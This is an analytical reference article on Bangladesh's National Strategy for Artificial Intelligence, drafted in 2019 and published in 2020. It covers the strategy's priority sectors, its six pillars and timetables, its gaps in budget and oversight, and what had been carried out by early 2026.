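# Bangladesh's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, drafted in 2019 and published in 2020

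## The 2019 draft: from Digital Bangladesh to seven priority sectors

Bangladesh's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence is the country's first government plan for AI. The Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division, part of the Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology, drafted it in 2019, and the published text is dated March 2020. The strategy names seven priority sectors, the parts of the economy and public services where the government wanted to use AI first. It divides the work into six lines of action, called pillars, with timetables that run to 2025. Since 2024 the government has been drafting a national AI policy to replace the strategy.

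### Digital Bangladesh and the bodies behind the strategy

The strategy came out of Digital Bangladesh, a plan to digitise the state and the economy by 2021 (hence its other name, Vision 2021), which Awami League leader Sheikh Hasina announced at the end of 2008. Zunaid Ahmed Palak, the state minister for ICT, described its four parts to Dettoni in *Minister for ICT hails Bangladesh's approach to Industry 4.0*: training people, connecting everyone to the internet, moving government online and building up a domestic ICT industry. Hasina's party stayed in power until 2024, so the same government ran Digital Bangladesh and wrote the AI strategy, which reads like a government's report on its own flagship programme.

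Two other public bodies recur in the strategy's history: the Bangladesh Computer Council (BCC) and a2i (Aspire to Innovate, formerly Access to Information). The BCC, a state agency under the ICT Division, trains IT workers, tests software and hardware, and develops Bangla-language tools such as speech-to-text. Its website hosts the 2019 draft and lists the AI strategy among the agency's work, alongside national strategies for robotics, the internet of things and blockchain. a2i is the government's programme for digital public services. A closing review by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) covers a2i's work up to 2019, from multimedia classrooms to the copying of its projects in Somalia. The March 2020 text does not credit a2i with the drafting, though a2i describes itself as a partner in the ICT Division's later AI work.

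The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Bangladesh's ICT Division, presents AI as the next stage of Digital Bangladesh. Digitisation had started a decade earlier, and AI "would work as an accelerator". As evidence of progress so far, the strategy reports that the country had 5,838 digital centres, local offices that bring government services to people who would otherwise go without them, and that these centres had delivered 422 million services. One national portal served more than 46,000 government offices and drew about 60 million citizens a month. Some 5,000 offices had switched to electronic filing.

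These figures count outlets and transactions, and the ICT Division gave no source, period or definition for them. The 422 million services work out at about 72,000 per centre, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether printing a form counts as a service. Other figures are inconsistent. Growth from $26 million in 2008 to about $1 billion refers to ICT exports in the summary but to the whole ICT market in the first chapter, and the date given for 5G is 2023 in one place and 2020 in another. A larger problem is that AI systems learn from data, and a network of counters and websites does not by itself produce data that a machine can use. In its chapter on challenges, the ICT Division acknowledged that ministries' administrative data was not available online and that ministries might not collect some of it digitally.

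### Versions, dates and legal status

The text went through at least three stages. The earliest on record is an outline with eight pillars and eight sectors. GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence and labour rights in the ready-made garments sector in Bangladesh* (2019), a civil-society report, summarises it from an article that S. Alam posted on Medium on 12 April 2019. That October, Palak told a session of the India Economic Summit in New Delhi that the ICT Division had prepared a preliminary draft, according to the news agency UNB (2019). A report by the state agency BSS (2019) gives the date as 4 October. It is unclear whether Palak meant the version now on BCC's website.

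The 2019 draft, the ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of Bangladesh*, is labelled "draft version 3.0". It cites economic growth for the fiscal year 2018–19, so it cannot be older than 2019, and its summary timetable starts that year with the creation of an AI task force. The March 2020 text repeats the draft almost word for word. The main change is that the timetable starts in 2020. The ICT Division also added an item or two to each sector's lists, including epidemic forecasting under health.

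Later sources date the strategy differently. The Commonwealth's repository entry, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2019, while Digital Watch's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* gives March 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Education Across Bangladesh* (Honda, Ahmed and Ramesh Vasudevan, 2025) cites it under 2021 in one place and calls it the 2020 strategy in others; nothing else points to a 2021 edition. The confusion also led Moinul Zaber, in *Time to adapt to AI* (The Daily Star, around January 2022), to hold the government to a superseded deadline. He found a draft still on the ICT Division's portal and relied on the draft's 2019 deadline for the task force, which the March 2020 text had already moved.

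It is not known who wrote the strategy. The March 2020 text names no drafters, describes no consultation and mentions no cabinet approval. Alam's article is only a lead on authorship. The one outside discussion on record appears in *Bangladesh*, a notice from CLDP, a US Commerce Department programme. CLDP held a video meeting between 13 Bangladeshis from inside and outside government and speakers from the State Department, the Brookings Institution, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The notice openly states the American interest, which included the ability of US companies to sell digital services in Bangladesh without "cumbersome restrictions". It dates the meeting to 10 March but gives no year, so the meeting may have come too late to influence the text.

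The best available statement on the strategy's legal status is in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, which says the ICT Division "has adopted" it. The title page likewise names the division as the only issuing body. No record of a cabinet decision has come to light, and the text cites no act of parliament as its basis. The strategy is therefore most safely treated as the policy document of one division, which assigned tasks to many other ministries without any visible power to make them comply. In *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, the columnist Wasif (2026) regards this lack of binding institutional commitments as a bigger cause of the strategy's later troubles than political upheaval.

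### The economic case and the argument about jobs

The ICT Division relied mostly on outside forecasts for its economic case. It used the consultancy Accenture's estimate, based on a study of 12 developed economies, that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 per cent. The ICT Division gave no reason to expect the same result in Bangladesh, which it described elsewhere as a heavily populated country with mostly low-level skills.

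The strategy appears to misuse a figure from the consultancy PwC. It first reports PwC's finding that 45 per cent of the world's economic gains from AI by 2030 will come from better products and the extra consumer demand they stimulate. A few pages later, beside an IMF growth figure, it states without a source that AI "could boost 45% of gain" in Bangladesh. PwC's figure is a share of the global gain, so it can't be used to work out how much any one country would receive. PwC's regional figures, which the ICT Division also quoted, are less encouraging, since China and North America take almost 70 per cent of the total and leave about 30 per cent for everyone else.

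The ICT Division also credited unnamed "global research firms" with a forecast that the economy would double within ten years. At 7.1 per cent a year, the IMF growth rate quoted in the same chapter, the economy would be 1.99 times as large after ten years, even without extra growth from AI.

The jobs forecast came from the World Economic Forum, which predicted 133 million new roles and 75 million displaced by 2022, a net gain of 58 million. These figures, too, contain nothing specific to Bangladesh. The strategy also makes a stronger claim than the title of the Forum article it cites, "AI and robots could create as many jobs as they displace". The strategy says they "would" create more. Even if the world gains jobs overall, a country could lose many if its workers do the tasks that machines take over first.

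According to GISWatch, a2i and the International Labour Organization had already estimated that automation might eliminate more than two million garment jobs, 60 per cent of the sector's total, by 2040. Garments bring in about 80 per cent of Bangladesh's exports, and the factories employ some 2.5 million women, often in the repetitive work most exposed to automation. The March 2020 text does not cite the estimate, although a2i is the government's own programme, and its manufacturing chapter never mentions garments.

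GISWatch criticised the April 2019 outline for not saying what would happen to displaced workers. Version 3.0 has a section on employment, in which the ICT Division accepted that new technology will at first cut the number of factory jobs. Bangladesh's manufacturing model has been to import machines and add labour locally, and the import duty on capital machinery (the machines factories use to make goods) is only 1 per cent. The Division argued that because foreign machines are so cheap, local firms have little reason to build their own, and graduates have few knowledge-intensive jobs. In its view, if Bangladesh learned to build machinery, local machines would cost less than imported ones, so factories could expand faster and would then employ the workers whom automation had displaced.

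The argument against the 1 per cent import duty depends on the claim that local machines would be cheaper, but the ICT Division offered no cost comparison. If local machines were already cheaper, so low a duty would hardly keep them off the market. If they are more expensive, raising the duty makes every factory pay more for equipment until local makers catch up, which slows the expansion that is supposed to create jobs. The strategy names no alternative rate and recommends only "policy reform" to encourage local innovation in machinery. The argument also conflicts with the strategy's first chapter, which lists duty-free import of capital machinery among the incentives it credits to Digital Bangladesh. The idea has some merit, since engineering skills often need a protected period to develop, but the benefits would take a long time to arrive, and the jobs at risk were in factories already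 running.

The strategy also reproduces a PwC diagram of how lost jobs come back, in which robots cut costs, firms lower prices, customers have more money to spend, and firms hire to meet the demand. Because Bangladesh exports clothing, many of those customers live abroad, so part of the new spending happens there too. For workers who lose their jobs, the ICT Division proposed apprenticeships, free or subsidised training and small loans to start businesses, but it set no budget for these measures.

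### Seven sectors, announced as eight

The opening of the third chapter mentions eight national priority sectors, but the list that follows has seven. Both version 3.0 and the March 2020 text contain this error, although their summaries give the correct number. It probably comes from the April 2019 outline, in which GISWatch found an eighth sector covering environment, water and renewable energy. The drafters seem to have removed that sector without changing the count. Honda and colleagues still reported eight priority sectors in 2025.

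The ICT Division wrote that it chose the sectors by their contribution to GDP and by people's basic needs. The GDP figures only weakly support its choices. It justified including public services by citing the 56.5 per cent of GDP that comes from "the service industry", which includes shops, banks and transport as well as government offices. The 29.2 per cent it gave for manufacturing must cover all industry, because that share, services and agriculture (14.2 per cent) add up to nearly 100 per cent of GDP.

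| Sector | Problem named | Some proposed uses | A central recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Administrative burden across some 2,700 government services | A digital assistant for citizens' questions; help in finding the right office; predictive monitoring | Let citizens and civil society help choose the first service to reform |
| Manufacturing | Obstacles to growth, which the text leaves vague; the remedies imply weak demand forecasting and skills | Predicting machine breakdowns; automated quality control; robots working beside people | Reform policy to encourage local machine-building |
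| Agriculture | Gaps in yields, crop disease, food waste and costly middlemen | Diagnosis of crop disease from photographs; sowing advice; weed detection | Bring farmers and experts together to find where AI fits |
| Transport | Congestion, unsafe roads, harassment and robbery | Traffic management; speed control; analysis of drivers' behaviour before licensing | Build a citywide road safety programme |
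| Skills and education | Teachers' capacity and preparation for future work | Personalised lessons; interactive tutoring; early warning about struggling students | Put AI in secondary and higher secondary curricula |
| Finance and trade | Fraud, limited access to credit and duplicated work | Fraud detection; loan decisions; automated customer support | Centralise and automate banks' identity checks on customers |
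| Health | Too few staff and too little money; patients pay about 60% of costs | Support for diagnosis; disease prediction from records; remote care | Create a central, connected health registry |

The strategy documents some problems much better than others. The case is clearest in health, where estimates dating back to 2011 show about three doctors and one nurse for every 10,000 people. With so few doctors, an assistant that sorts patients or suggests a diagnosis would be clearly useful. The strategy is right to put the registry first, because the records needed to predict disease do not yet exist. On education, the text mostly lists successes, such as the rise in primary enrolment from 80 per cent in 2000 to 100 per cent in 2015, and then mentions "some problems". Honda and colleagues found few details in it on how the government would bring AI into teaching.

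The March 2020 text proposes about sixty uses of AI across the seven sectors, but the sector chapter gives no cost, rank or date for any of them. Some, such as software to evaluate job candidates or track crime in real time, could do serious harm if they went wrong, yet the idea that people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions appears only in later chapters. Zaber, in The Daily Star, recommended starting with a single sector instead, perhaps agriculture or textiles, and putting all the research and planning effort there.

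Agriculture was a reasonable candidate for a priority sector. According to the ICT Division, it supports more than three-quarters of the rural population. The state could already reach farmers through 245 agricultural information centres, a web portal, a telephone hotline and bank accounts that a farmer could open with 10 taka (about 12 US cents). An AI system could deliver advice through the same channels.

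The strategy's entry on diagnosing crop diseases from photographs is only five words long, so it leaves out what the plan would have involved. A farmer would photograph a spotted leaf, and a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of healthy and diseased plants would identify the most likely disease. The service would then suggest a treatment. To be reliable in Bangladesh, the model would need pictures of local varieties in local fields, agronomists to label them, and trials to find out how often it is wrong, because a farmer who sprays for the wrong disease loses both the crop and the money spent on spraying. Advice would have to be in Bangla, and some farmers would need it by voice.

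The other farming proposals have similar needs. Sowing advice would draw on soil maps, weather and satellite images of crop growth. Sensors would detect weeds and select the herbicide, so that farmers spray less. The ICT Division wrote that work on satellite crop mapping, field sensors and cow behaviour was under way, but it named no project, place or result. It also recommended early warning of disease after harvest and tools that connect small farmers directly with buyers. Connecting farmers with buyers is only partly a matter for AI, because middlemen may also provide transport and loans.

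Agriculture also exposes a gap in the strategy's employment argument. The strategy lists agricultural robots and a reduced farm workload among its uses of AI, and treats the rising cost of farm labour as a problem for technology to solve. That cost is a problem for landowners, but it is also the labourers' wages. The plan to absorb displaced workers through locally built machinery applied only to factories.

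## The March 2020 plan: six pillars, new institutions and a five-year timetable

The proposals for farming and other sectors all depended on resources that were scarce in Bangladesh, such as trained people, usable data, computing power and money. The fourth chapter of the March 2020 text addresses these shortages under six pillars: research, skills, data and infrastructure, ethics and law, start-ups, and industrial use.

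Bangladesh's ICT Division gave every pillar the same layout. Each begins with a list of aims, called a strategic brief. A table then divides the work into yearly stages and lists each stage's actions, lead ministry and "stakeholders" (the ministries, agencies, universities and trade bodies that would take part). Five pillars have five stages, from 2020–21 to 2024–25. The data pillar has only four and ends in 2023–24, probably by mistake. Its last stage covered two years, 2022–24, in the ICT Division's 2019 draft, but lost its second year when the division delayed the whole timetable by a year.

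The eight pillars of the April 2019 outline, as listed by GISWatch, resemble the eight policy areas that Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, used to compare 18 governments' AI strategies for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Three headings are the same in both lists: AI in government, data and digital infrastructure, and the industrialisation of AI technologies. By version 3.0 the drafters had dropped two pillars, AI in government and inclusive AI. Government use remained as a priority sector, but inclusion was no longer a separate area of work. The 2020 edition of *Building an AI World* names these same two areas as the ones where national strategies had the least specific measures. None of the actions in the Bangladeshi strategy's six tables concerns women, although Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, credit the strategy with support for women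 in AI.

### The research pillar, year by year

In 2020–21 the ICT Division would write a national strategy for AI research, together with four ministries, universities and companies.

The division's parent, the Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology, would lead in 2021–22 and set up the institutions. The table lists a National AI Research Center, a centre of excellence, research centres inside universities and an "AI sandbox". The sandbox would be a test environment shared by companies and academics, and private partners would help build it.

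In 2022–23 the ICT Division would lead again. It would choose the most promising research fields, raise money for them, offer scholarships for advanced research and help bring results to market. The Atomic Energy Commission and the state's council for scientific and industrial research would join the stakeholders at this stage.

The National AI Task Force would lead in 2023–24, forming partnerships with research centres abroad, raising international funds and attracting Bangladeshi researchers living overseas. In 2024–25 the ministry would finish the programme with a Bangladesh AI Innovation Hub, made up of an open research platform, shared infrastructure and a "knowledge center".

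The order of the middle years is odd, because the government would open a national research centre a year before deciding what it should study or finding money for the research. The pillar's own brief has a more sensible order, in which the government chooses the fields and allocates a budget before establishing the centre. A small centre could perhaps have started first and helped to pick the fields, but the ICT Division did not argue for this. It also did not explain how the research centre, the centre of excellence and the hub would differ.

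The task force's place in the plan is even less clear. "Build AI Task Force" is the first item in the strategy's summary timetable, under 2020, but none of the six pillar tables includes creating it, so no ministry was responsible for doing so. Among those tables, only the research table mentions the task force, and only from 2023–24. The strategy does not specify who would sit on it, who would appoint its members or what it could order a ministry to do, though its annex includes an example from abroad, an 11-member task force formed by Kenya.

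### The other five pillars

The table below gives the main actions for each year, with the lead body in brackets.

| Pillar | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Write a skills strategy (ICT Division) | Open a National AI Training Institute (labour ministry) | Put AI in curricula; search for talent (ICT Division) | Start a local AI marketplace; update curricula (labour ministry) | Open the marketplace wider; promote outsourcing and exports (labour ministry) |
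| Data and infrastructure | Write a strategy (posts and telecommunications ministry) | Build data centres, shared cloud, high-performance computing and 5G (telecommunications regulator) | Set data standards and prepare data (ICT Division) | Launch data-driven services and a national dashboard (ICT Division) | No stage |
| Ethics and law | Write a data-sharing policy, a privacy law and an AI security policy (Bureau of Statistics) | Hold seminars and inform the public (ICT Division) | Publish and enforce the laws (law ministry) | Write guidelines on algorithms and the right to an explanation (ICT Division) | Form a legal committee; monitor and regulate (ICT Division) |
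| Start-ups | Write partnership and procurement rules (ICT Division) | Raise a public-private fund; allocate a budget (planning ministry) | Help firms with revenue models, law and technology (ICT Division) | Finance expansion; build a National AI Marketplace (ICT Division) | Attract new innovators (ICT Division) |
| Industrial use | Choose priority areas; write sector strategies (planning ministry) | Write sector roadmaps; allocate a budget (planning ministry) | Build prototypes and run pilots (ICT Division) | Introduce AI on a large scale (ICT Division) | Assess social and economic progress (ICT Division) |

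The ICT Division gave itself the lead in 16 of the 29 stages across the six pillars, and its parent ministry leads three more. This kept most of the work with the body that wrote the plan and had a reason to want it done, but the ministries that run schools, hospitals and farms lead no stage. For example, the ICT Division would lead the introduction of AI into curricula in 2022–23, while the skills table lists the Ministry of Education only in the first year, when the division would write the strategy.

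The skills pillar contains one of the plan's two numerical targets, to train an initial 50,000 people in emerging technologies within five years. Those technologies include the internet of things, blockchain and big data as well as AI, so fewer than 50,000 would be AI specialists. In the plan's chapter on challenges, the ICT Division suggested three- or six-month courses for staff who would bring AI into government offices. Short courses can teach people to use and manage AI tools, but they will not produce many researchers.

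The target of 50,000 trainees is small, given that the ICT Division described skilling and reskilling as the only way to deal with job losses. The International Labour Organization and a2i estimated that more than two million garment jobs were at risk by 2040. Even if every trainee were a garment worker, 50,000 would be about 2.5 per cent of that number. The pillar's labour statistics are also wrong. It lists 54.1 million men and 8.3 million women as working in "industry", which would be 38 per cent of the whole population. The figures may be for all employment.

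Much of the skills pillar is about jobs abroad. It includes training for overseas employment in 2021–22 and more overseas opportunities in 2024–25, and its stakeholders include the government's agencies for migrant workers. This made economic sense because workers abroad send home a great deal of money. But it fits poorly with the research pillar, in which the task force would try to bring Bangladeshi researchers back.

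The strategy schedules the data pillar's heaviest building work for a single year, 2021–22. The telecommunications regulator would oversee a Tier-IV data centre (the top grade for reliability), a stronger national data centre, a shared cloud for AI developers, high-performance computing, disaster recovery and a nationwide 5G network. Some of this already existed, since the strategy's summary lists a Tier-IV data centre among Digital Bangladesh's past investments. The strategy gives two launch dates for 5G, 2020 and 2023, and the later one falls after the year set for nationwide coverage.

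The plan schedules rules for collecting and using data only for 2022–23, after the computers. The ICT Division could have started on these rules much earlier, because agreeing on standards costs little, and without them ministries keep producing records that no one can combine. A health registry, for example, needs every hospital to record a patient's identity and diagnosis in the same form. The pillar's introduction says the government had already opened its datasets, but the chapter on challenges calls the lack of open data a major obstacle.

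The plan's other numerical target is to fund and support 1,000 AI start-ups within five years. According to the same page, Bangladeshis were founding about 200 digital start-ups a year and had about 1,000 at the end of 2018. At that pace, every digital start-up founded over the five years would have to be an AI company to meet the target, unless the government also counted older firms that adopted AI. The plan does not specify how much support each start-up would receive or define an AI start-up, and a loose definition would make the target much easier to meet.

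The start-up pillar has one practical idea, a government procurement policy for AI start-ups. A young company often needs a first large customer more than a grant, and the state was the obvious buyer for many of the proposed public services. The National AI Marketplace is harder to assess because the skills pillar has two AI marketplaces of its own, one "local" and one "open", and the text does not explain what anyone would trade on them or whether all three are the same project.

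The industrial pillar has the best sequence, moving from prototypes to pilots, then feedback, and only then large-scale use. It allows one year for the pilots, which might be enough for a tool that predicts machine breakdowns but is short for one that helps to diagnose patients. Its first task is to select priority areas, although the previous chapter already named seven. This pillar also contains the first mention of the garment industry, a passing remark that it is performing well.

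### Law, accountability and AI safety

Under the timetable for ethics and law, the government would write a data-sharing policy, a law on data ethics and privacy, and a policy on the security of AI systems in 2020–21. The Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics would lead this work, although its expertise is in data and it does not draft laws. The law ministry would then publish and enforce the law and policies in 2022–23. A legal committee and efforts to "sensitize policy makers" would follow in 2024–25. Both come late, since a committee of lawyers would be most useful while the laws were being written.

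The guideline on the right to an explanation is due in 2023–24. If a bank's software refused a farmer a loan, for example, such a right would require the bank to give the reason, and the farmer could then correct a wrong record or challenge the decision. Under the industrial pillar, the pilots would be over by then and large-scale use would be starting, so people affected by the pilots would have had no such guideline to rely on.

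The ICT Division acknowledged that it is often very hard to know why an algorithm reached a decision, and that there were no clear rules on who was responsible when something went wrong. To address this, it pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and called for a right to an explanation "in each and every process". That is broader than the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions mainly cover those that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. It would also be hard to achieve with complex models, which the ICT Division had just described as opaque. A bank, for example, could use a simpler model whose reasons it can state, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, or give an approximate explanation of a complex one. The strategy does not specify which would be acceptable.

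The GDPR also depends on independent authorities that investigate complaints and impose fines, but the strategy plans none. Its only provision for oversight is "monitoring & regulation" in 2024–25 under the ICT Division, which would therefore have supervised a technology it was also promoting and funding.

The ICT Division gave AI safety a single sentence, defining it as the ethics needed to avoid accidents and "unintended and harmful behavior" that result from the poor design of AI systems. This definition is reasonable but covers only part of the subject. It includes a diagnostic tool that misses a disease because its makers trained it on the wrong patients, but not deliberate misuse or a system that works as its owner intends and still harms people. No pillar requires testing a system before use or reporting accidents afterwards. The health sector's recommendations come closest, calling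 for controls that match the level of risk and tools designed around how medical staff actually work.

The strategy's section on accountability probably borrows from *AI Policy Challenges*, by Davey (2018), a list of ten problems published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The strategy's phrase "an unwanted inversion" is hard to understand except as a clumsy paraphrase of Davey's "undesirable effects". Its passages on how people will relate to AI systems also closely resemble Davey's.

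The strategy's chapter on challenges omits some of the problems on Davey's list, including surveillance and AI that surpasses human abilities. The second omission is odd, because the strategy's first chapter predicts that AI may become superior to humans in every way "in near future", but a government that did not expect to build such systems could reasonably leave them to others. Omitting surveillance was a more serious mistake, since the strategy itself proposes tracking crime data in real time.

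### Money and measurement

The strategy gives no total budget, no figure for any pillar and no estimate of what any institution would cost. Sultana and colleagues write that it "incorporates budget planning", but it only lists "budget allocation" among the actions for start-ups and industrial use in 2021–22. The brief for the start-up pillar begins with the need for a national AI budget.

The Ministry of Finance leads none of the 29 stages. It is listed as a stakeholder in parts of the start-up and industrial pillars, but not in the tables for research and skills. In the table for data and infrastructure, it is included only in the later stages, under "all govt. ministries". Those pillars cover the new institutes, the computing facilities and the 5G network, so the ministry that controls public spending has no specific role in the most expensive items.

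The strategy treats funding as important, since its annex compares 28 countries partly by how much they were spending. The sentences that introduce the annex's table, on nine governments with "fully funded" strategies, come word for word from Dutton, but the table is three times as long and includes countries that had only announced a strategy. It lists $4 million over two years for Sweden, $11.7 million in 2018 for Denmark and $3.38 billion for Germany, but has no row for Bangladesh.

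The annex is an unreliable guide to what a strategy costs. The entry for Japan is private investment, and the one for the United Arab Emirates covers the previous ten years. India's "$957 bn by 2035" looks like a forecast of AI's benefit to the economy, and Dutton had classed India's strategy as unfunded. The table also puts the GDP of the United States at $20.50 billion, a thousandth of its true size. The Danish figure might still have been useful to the drafters, because it showed that a national strategy could have a modest budget.

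The strategy gives almost as little detail on measurement. Apart from the targets of 50,000 trainees and 1,000 start-ups, its tables list actions with dates, and many of these, such as "capacity development" or "facilitate innovations", have no clear point of completion. According to the conclusion, "concrete success indicators" will benefit citizens, but the strategy contains none. It could have used the number of ministries publishing records in a common format as an indicator for the data pillar, and the share of crop diseases that a tool identified correctly as one for agriculture. The industrial pillar includes an assessment of social and economic progress in 2024–25, but no requirement to record a baseline for comparison.

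### The case for a first statement of direction

The strategy looks more useful as a guide for later decisions than as a plan ready to carry out. Dutton found that only nine of the 18 strategies published by November 2018 had funding and specific policies. The other nine, including China's, were what he called guiding documents, which set objectives for future policy. China's government later announced a $2 billion AI park and published a school textbook on AI. In Britain, an independent review made 18 recommendations in October 2017, and the government adopted many of them in a funded strategy six months later.

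The March 2020 text is much like these guiding documents. In five of its six pillars, the first year's work is to write a further strategy, and those later strategies could have included the budget. The government did not yet know what its data were worth or how many specialists it had, so it was reasonable to publish a general direction first. The annex shows that Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Malaysia, all richer countries, had only begun work on a strategy by then.

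The tables were also useful because they gave each stage a year and a responsible body. Wasif, who is otherwise critical, calls the roadmaps "detailed". Ministers and journalists could look up which body was supposed to open the training institute, for example, and question it if it did not.

This defence depends on the follow-up. The British and Chinese documents mattered because governments then funded them and made specific decisions to carry them out. The March 2020 text does not require the follow-up strategies to include costs, and it sets no consequence for a ministry that fails to write one. The first institutions were due in 2021–22, so the ICT Division, its parent ministry and the planning ministry had about a year to produce five further strategies and find the money for them.

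## What was carried out between 2020 and 2024

Nobody appears to have audited the strategy, and no progress report from the ICT Division has been found. The evidence comes from a review of AI in education, an assessment of the country's readiness for AI and news reports about individual projects. None of it connects a finished project to the strategy. Some of what the strategy called for exists, but other programmes produced it, and part of it is older than the strategy.

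The Tier-IV data centre is the clearest example of a project that predates the strategy, because Bangladesh's ICT Division had already listed it as a past investment in the 2019 draft. The government had also announced its 5G plans by then, so neither can count as a result of the strategy. To show that the strategy had an effect, one would need a budget line, a founding order or a statement from an official that gave the strategy as the reason for a project.

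The table shows the results of this test for the main promises. "Unsettled" means neither Honda and colleagues nor Wasif reported the outcome, so the government may or may not have kept the promise.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Task Force | 2020 | No public trace |
| National AI Research Center | 2021–22 | No public trace |
| National AI Training Institute | 2021–22 | Unclear; a "National AI Institute" dates from 2023 |
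| 50,000 people trained in emerging technologies | 2025 | No published count; large online courses under another programme |
| AI in curricula | 2022–23 | Not done in schools by 2025 |
| Tier-IV data centre | 2021–22 | Done under another programme, before the strategy |
| Shared cloud and high-performance computing | 2021–22 | Partly done, in January 2026, with no known link to the strategy |
| Nationwide 5G | 2021–22 | Unsettled; 5G plans predate the strategy |
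| Privacy law | 2020–21 | Partly done; still a draft in May 2025 |
| Guideline on the right to an explanation | 2023–24 | Unsettled |
| Funding and support for 1,000 AI start-ups | 2025 | Unsettled |
| National AI Marketplace | 2023–24 | Unsettled |

### Schools and a2i's tools

Outsiders have checked the education part of the strategy more fully than any other. In April 2025, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked EdTech Hub, a research partnership, for a quick review, which Honda and colleagues published that October. They searched online for policies and products, then interviewed 11 people from government, companies, universities and development agencies over five days in May. They found the interviewees through their own networks. None came from the ICT Division, which was supposed to lead more than half of the strategy's stages, so the findings don't include the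 views of the officials most likely to know of unpublished progress.

Honda and colleagues concluded that progress on the strategy's education actions "appears limited". Some teachers had received training, but a2i was still developing its course on AI for teachers. The review describes two workshops. One, in September 2023, brought together 42 primary teachers, officials and curriculum experts, and the other gave 50 ICT teachers five days of general training with the chip maker Intel. The Asian Development Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Education in Bangladesh* describes its work with primary teachers in 2023 and 2024 as the first small-scale training of its kind. That training came more than three years after the strategy, in one of the world's largest school systems.

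AI had not reached the school curriculum either. Adhikari, Tamang and colleagues (2026) used official readiness reports to compare four South Asian countries in *AI Governance and Readiness in Education and the Sustainable Development Goal 4*. They write that ICT courses in Bangladesh still had no dedicated content on AI or its ethics. More than 75 per cent of secondary schools had computers, but only 53 per cent had internet access. A development agency told Honda and colleagues that, according to its internal data, 70 per cent of teachers lacked basic digital skills. A new syllabus would have done little in many schools without internet access and teacher training. The skills pillar also gave no role to the Ministry of Primary and Mass Education, which runs primary schools.

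a2i built Noipunno, the government's most ambitious AI tool for schools, for a wider curriculum reform. Noipunno summarised students' assessment results for their teachers and suggested how to help the students improve. a2i used ChatGPT and other large language models to design these suggestions. The tool resembles the early warning about struggling students that the strategy proposed as one use of AI in education, but no known document connects the two.

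According to a2i, Noipunno reached 10 million students before it stalled because of "political changes". Since teachers were the users, the figure probably counts students whose results were in the system, and does not show that anyone learned more. Honda and colleagues suggest reviving the tool as a pilot. This would be a good chance to test whether the tool's suggestions help, which should have been done before a rollout on this scale.

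a2i also runs MuktoPaath, an e-learning platform with more than 200 courses and two million learners. It now uses AI to recommend courses and has a chatbot for users' questions. a2i launched the platform in 2016, so the strategy cannot explain its existence, although it might have encouraged the newer features.

### The missing institutions and the 50,000 trainees

There is no public evidence of the National AI Task Force, such as an order creating it, a list of members or a record of a meeting. This gap affected the research pillar most, because the task force was supposed to lead its work in 2023–24.

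There is no sign of the National AI Research Center either. Honda and colleagues found AI laboratories at universities, including one at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology (BUET), but do not attribute them to the strategy. Adhikari and colleagues report that the number of AI papers from Bangladesh rose from 207 in 2013 to 1,998 in 2021, and most of that growth came before the centre was due to open.

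The Bangladeshi government gave $2 million to a project led by Mohammad Ruhul Amin, a Bangladeshi-born computer scientist at Fordham University in New York, to build the groundwork for AI in Bangla, according to the university. The strategy included a plan to attract researchers like Amin, but the plan depended on the task force, and no link between the grant and the strategy is known.

The project that most resembles the planned research centre began after the strategy's timetable had ended. MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh to establish $13 million AI hub with South Korean support* describes a national hub in Dhaka for AI training, applied research and work with industry, due to run from 2026 to 2029. South Korea is funding it entirely through a grant, and the Bangladesh Hi-Tech Park Authority, an agency under the ICT Division, will carry it out.

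It is unclear whether the government set up the National AI Training Institute, which the strategy assigned to the labour ministry. Honda and colleagues count a "National AI Institute", which opened in 2023, as progress on the skills pillar, though they found little public information about its activities or results. There is no public evidence that the ministry set up this institute, and its operator is unclear. Its website has a .org address, while MuktoPaath, for example, has a government one. The address is only weak evidence that the institute is outside government, but the similar name is not enough to show that it is the one the government planned, since a private organisation can also call itself national.

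In September 2025 the Hi-Tech Park Authority signed an agreement with BUET for another institution, the Institute of Frontier Technology. DigiBangla Tech's *BUET Boosts Bangladesh's Frontier Technology Training* (2025) lists machine learning, AI, data science and cybersecurity among the institute's future courses. The new institute suggests that officials still saw a gap in AI training two years after the National AI Institute opened. It belongs to a separate construction project, so it is not evidence that the strategy was delivered late.

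There is no public count of people trained towards the target of 50,000. UNDP's *Empowering Youth With Digital Skills and AI* reports that more than 450,000 young people have received certified online training through MuktoPaath, nine times the target. Its examples are Python programming, cybersecurity and digital marketing, but the strategy meant skills in technologies such as AI, blockchain and big data. Python could reasonably count as preparation for AI work, unlike digital marketing. UNDP supports a2i, so it is reporting on its own programme.

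By September 2025 the government was again planning large-scale AI training. TechWorld BD's *Bangladesh to arrange nationwide AI training* (2025) reports that Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the senior official for telecommunications and IT in the interim government that followed Hasina's, announced at a scout gathering that nationwide courses were planned.

### Computing power, start-up money and privacy

In the strategy, the government promised AI developers a shared national cloud in 2021–22. In January 2026 Taiyeb announced on Facebook that the Hi-Tech Park Authority had connected more than 20 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI, to a cloud platform. MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh launches first shared GPU cloud facility to boost AI, research* (2026) describes the platform as the first such facility in the country's public sector, which would mean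 the government delivered the shared cloud about four years late.

The facility is also small. Its twenty chips use Nvidia's 2017 Volta design. They could help a university team train a model to recognise crop diseases, for example, but they are far too few to build a competitive large language model. The BCC's National Data Centre team maintains the service, so it has a permanent owner.

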